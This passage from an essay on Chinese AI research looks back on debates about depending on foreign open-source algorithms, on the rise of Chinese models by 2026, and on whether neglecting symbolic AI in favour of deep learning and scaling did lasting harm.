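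Qin added that China risked becoming a "software assembly plant" for foreign open-source algorithms. That fear now looks much less justified. In 2025 Chai listed models from Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among those constantly setting new leaderboard records, and in 2026 the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. These models still rely on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so Wan had a point about where the basic ideas came from.

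It is harder to tell whether neglecting other methods did lasting harm. Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (张钹, 朱军, 苏航, 2020), of Tsinghua University, argued in *迈向第三代人工智能* that neural networks seemed set to replace symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and that neither could reach real human intelligence alone. Their caution has some historical support. Symbolic AI had once dominated the field in the same way, and neural networks survived partly because a few researchers such as Hinton kept working on them when they were out of favour. There is a case for funding unfashionable methods even if deep learning keeps succeeding, because nobody can be sure which method will win, just as nobody could in 1995.

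Deep learning has also absorbed some strengths of rival approaches, as in Lake's own 2023 network for combining made-up words. Chen had predicted that the two approaches would merge. They roughly did, though the neural network plays a larger part than Chen probably expected.

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, reports that Zhu said in a later speech that AI hype in China had diverged from reality, and that state media gave the speech little coverage. In July 2026 Zhu was still arguing against relying on scaling, meaning ever larger models, more data and more computing power. Junping Zhang's comment that September about learning complicated rules from data sounds more favourable to scaling than Zhu's position, but it doesn't show which side Zhang took in 2019.
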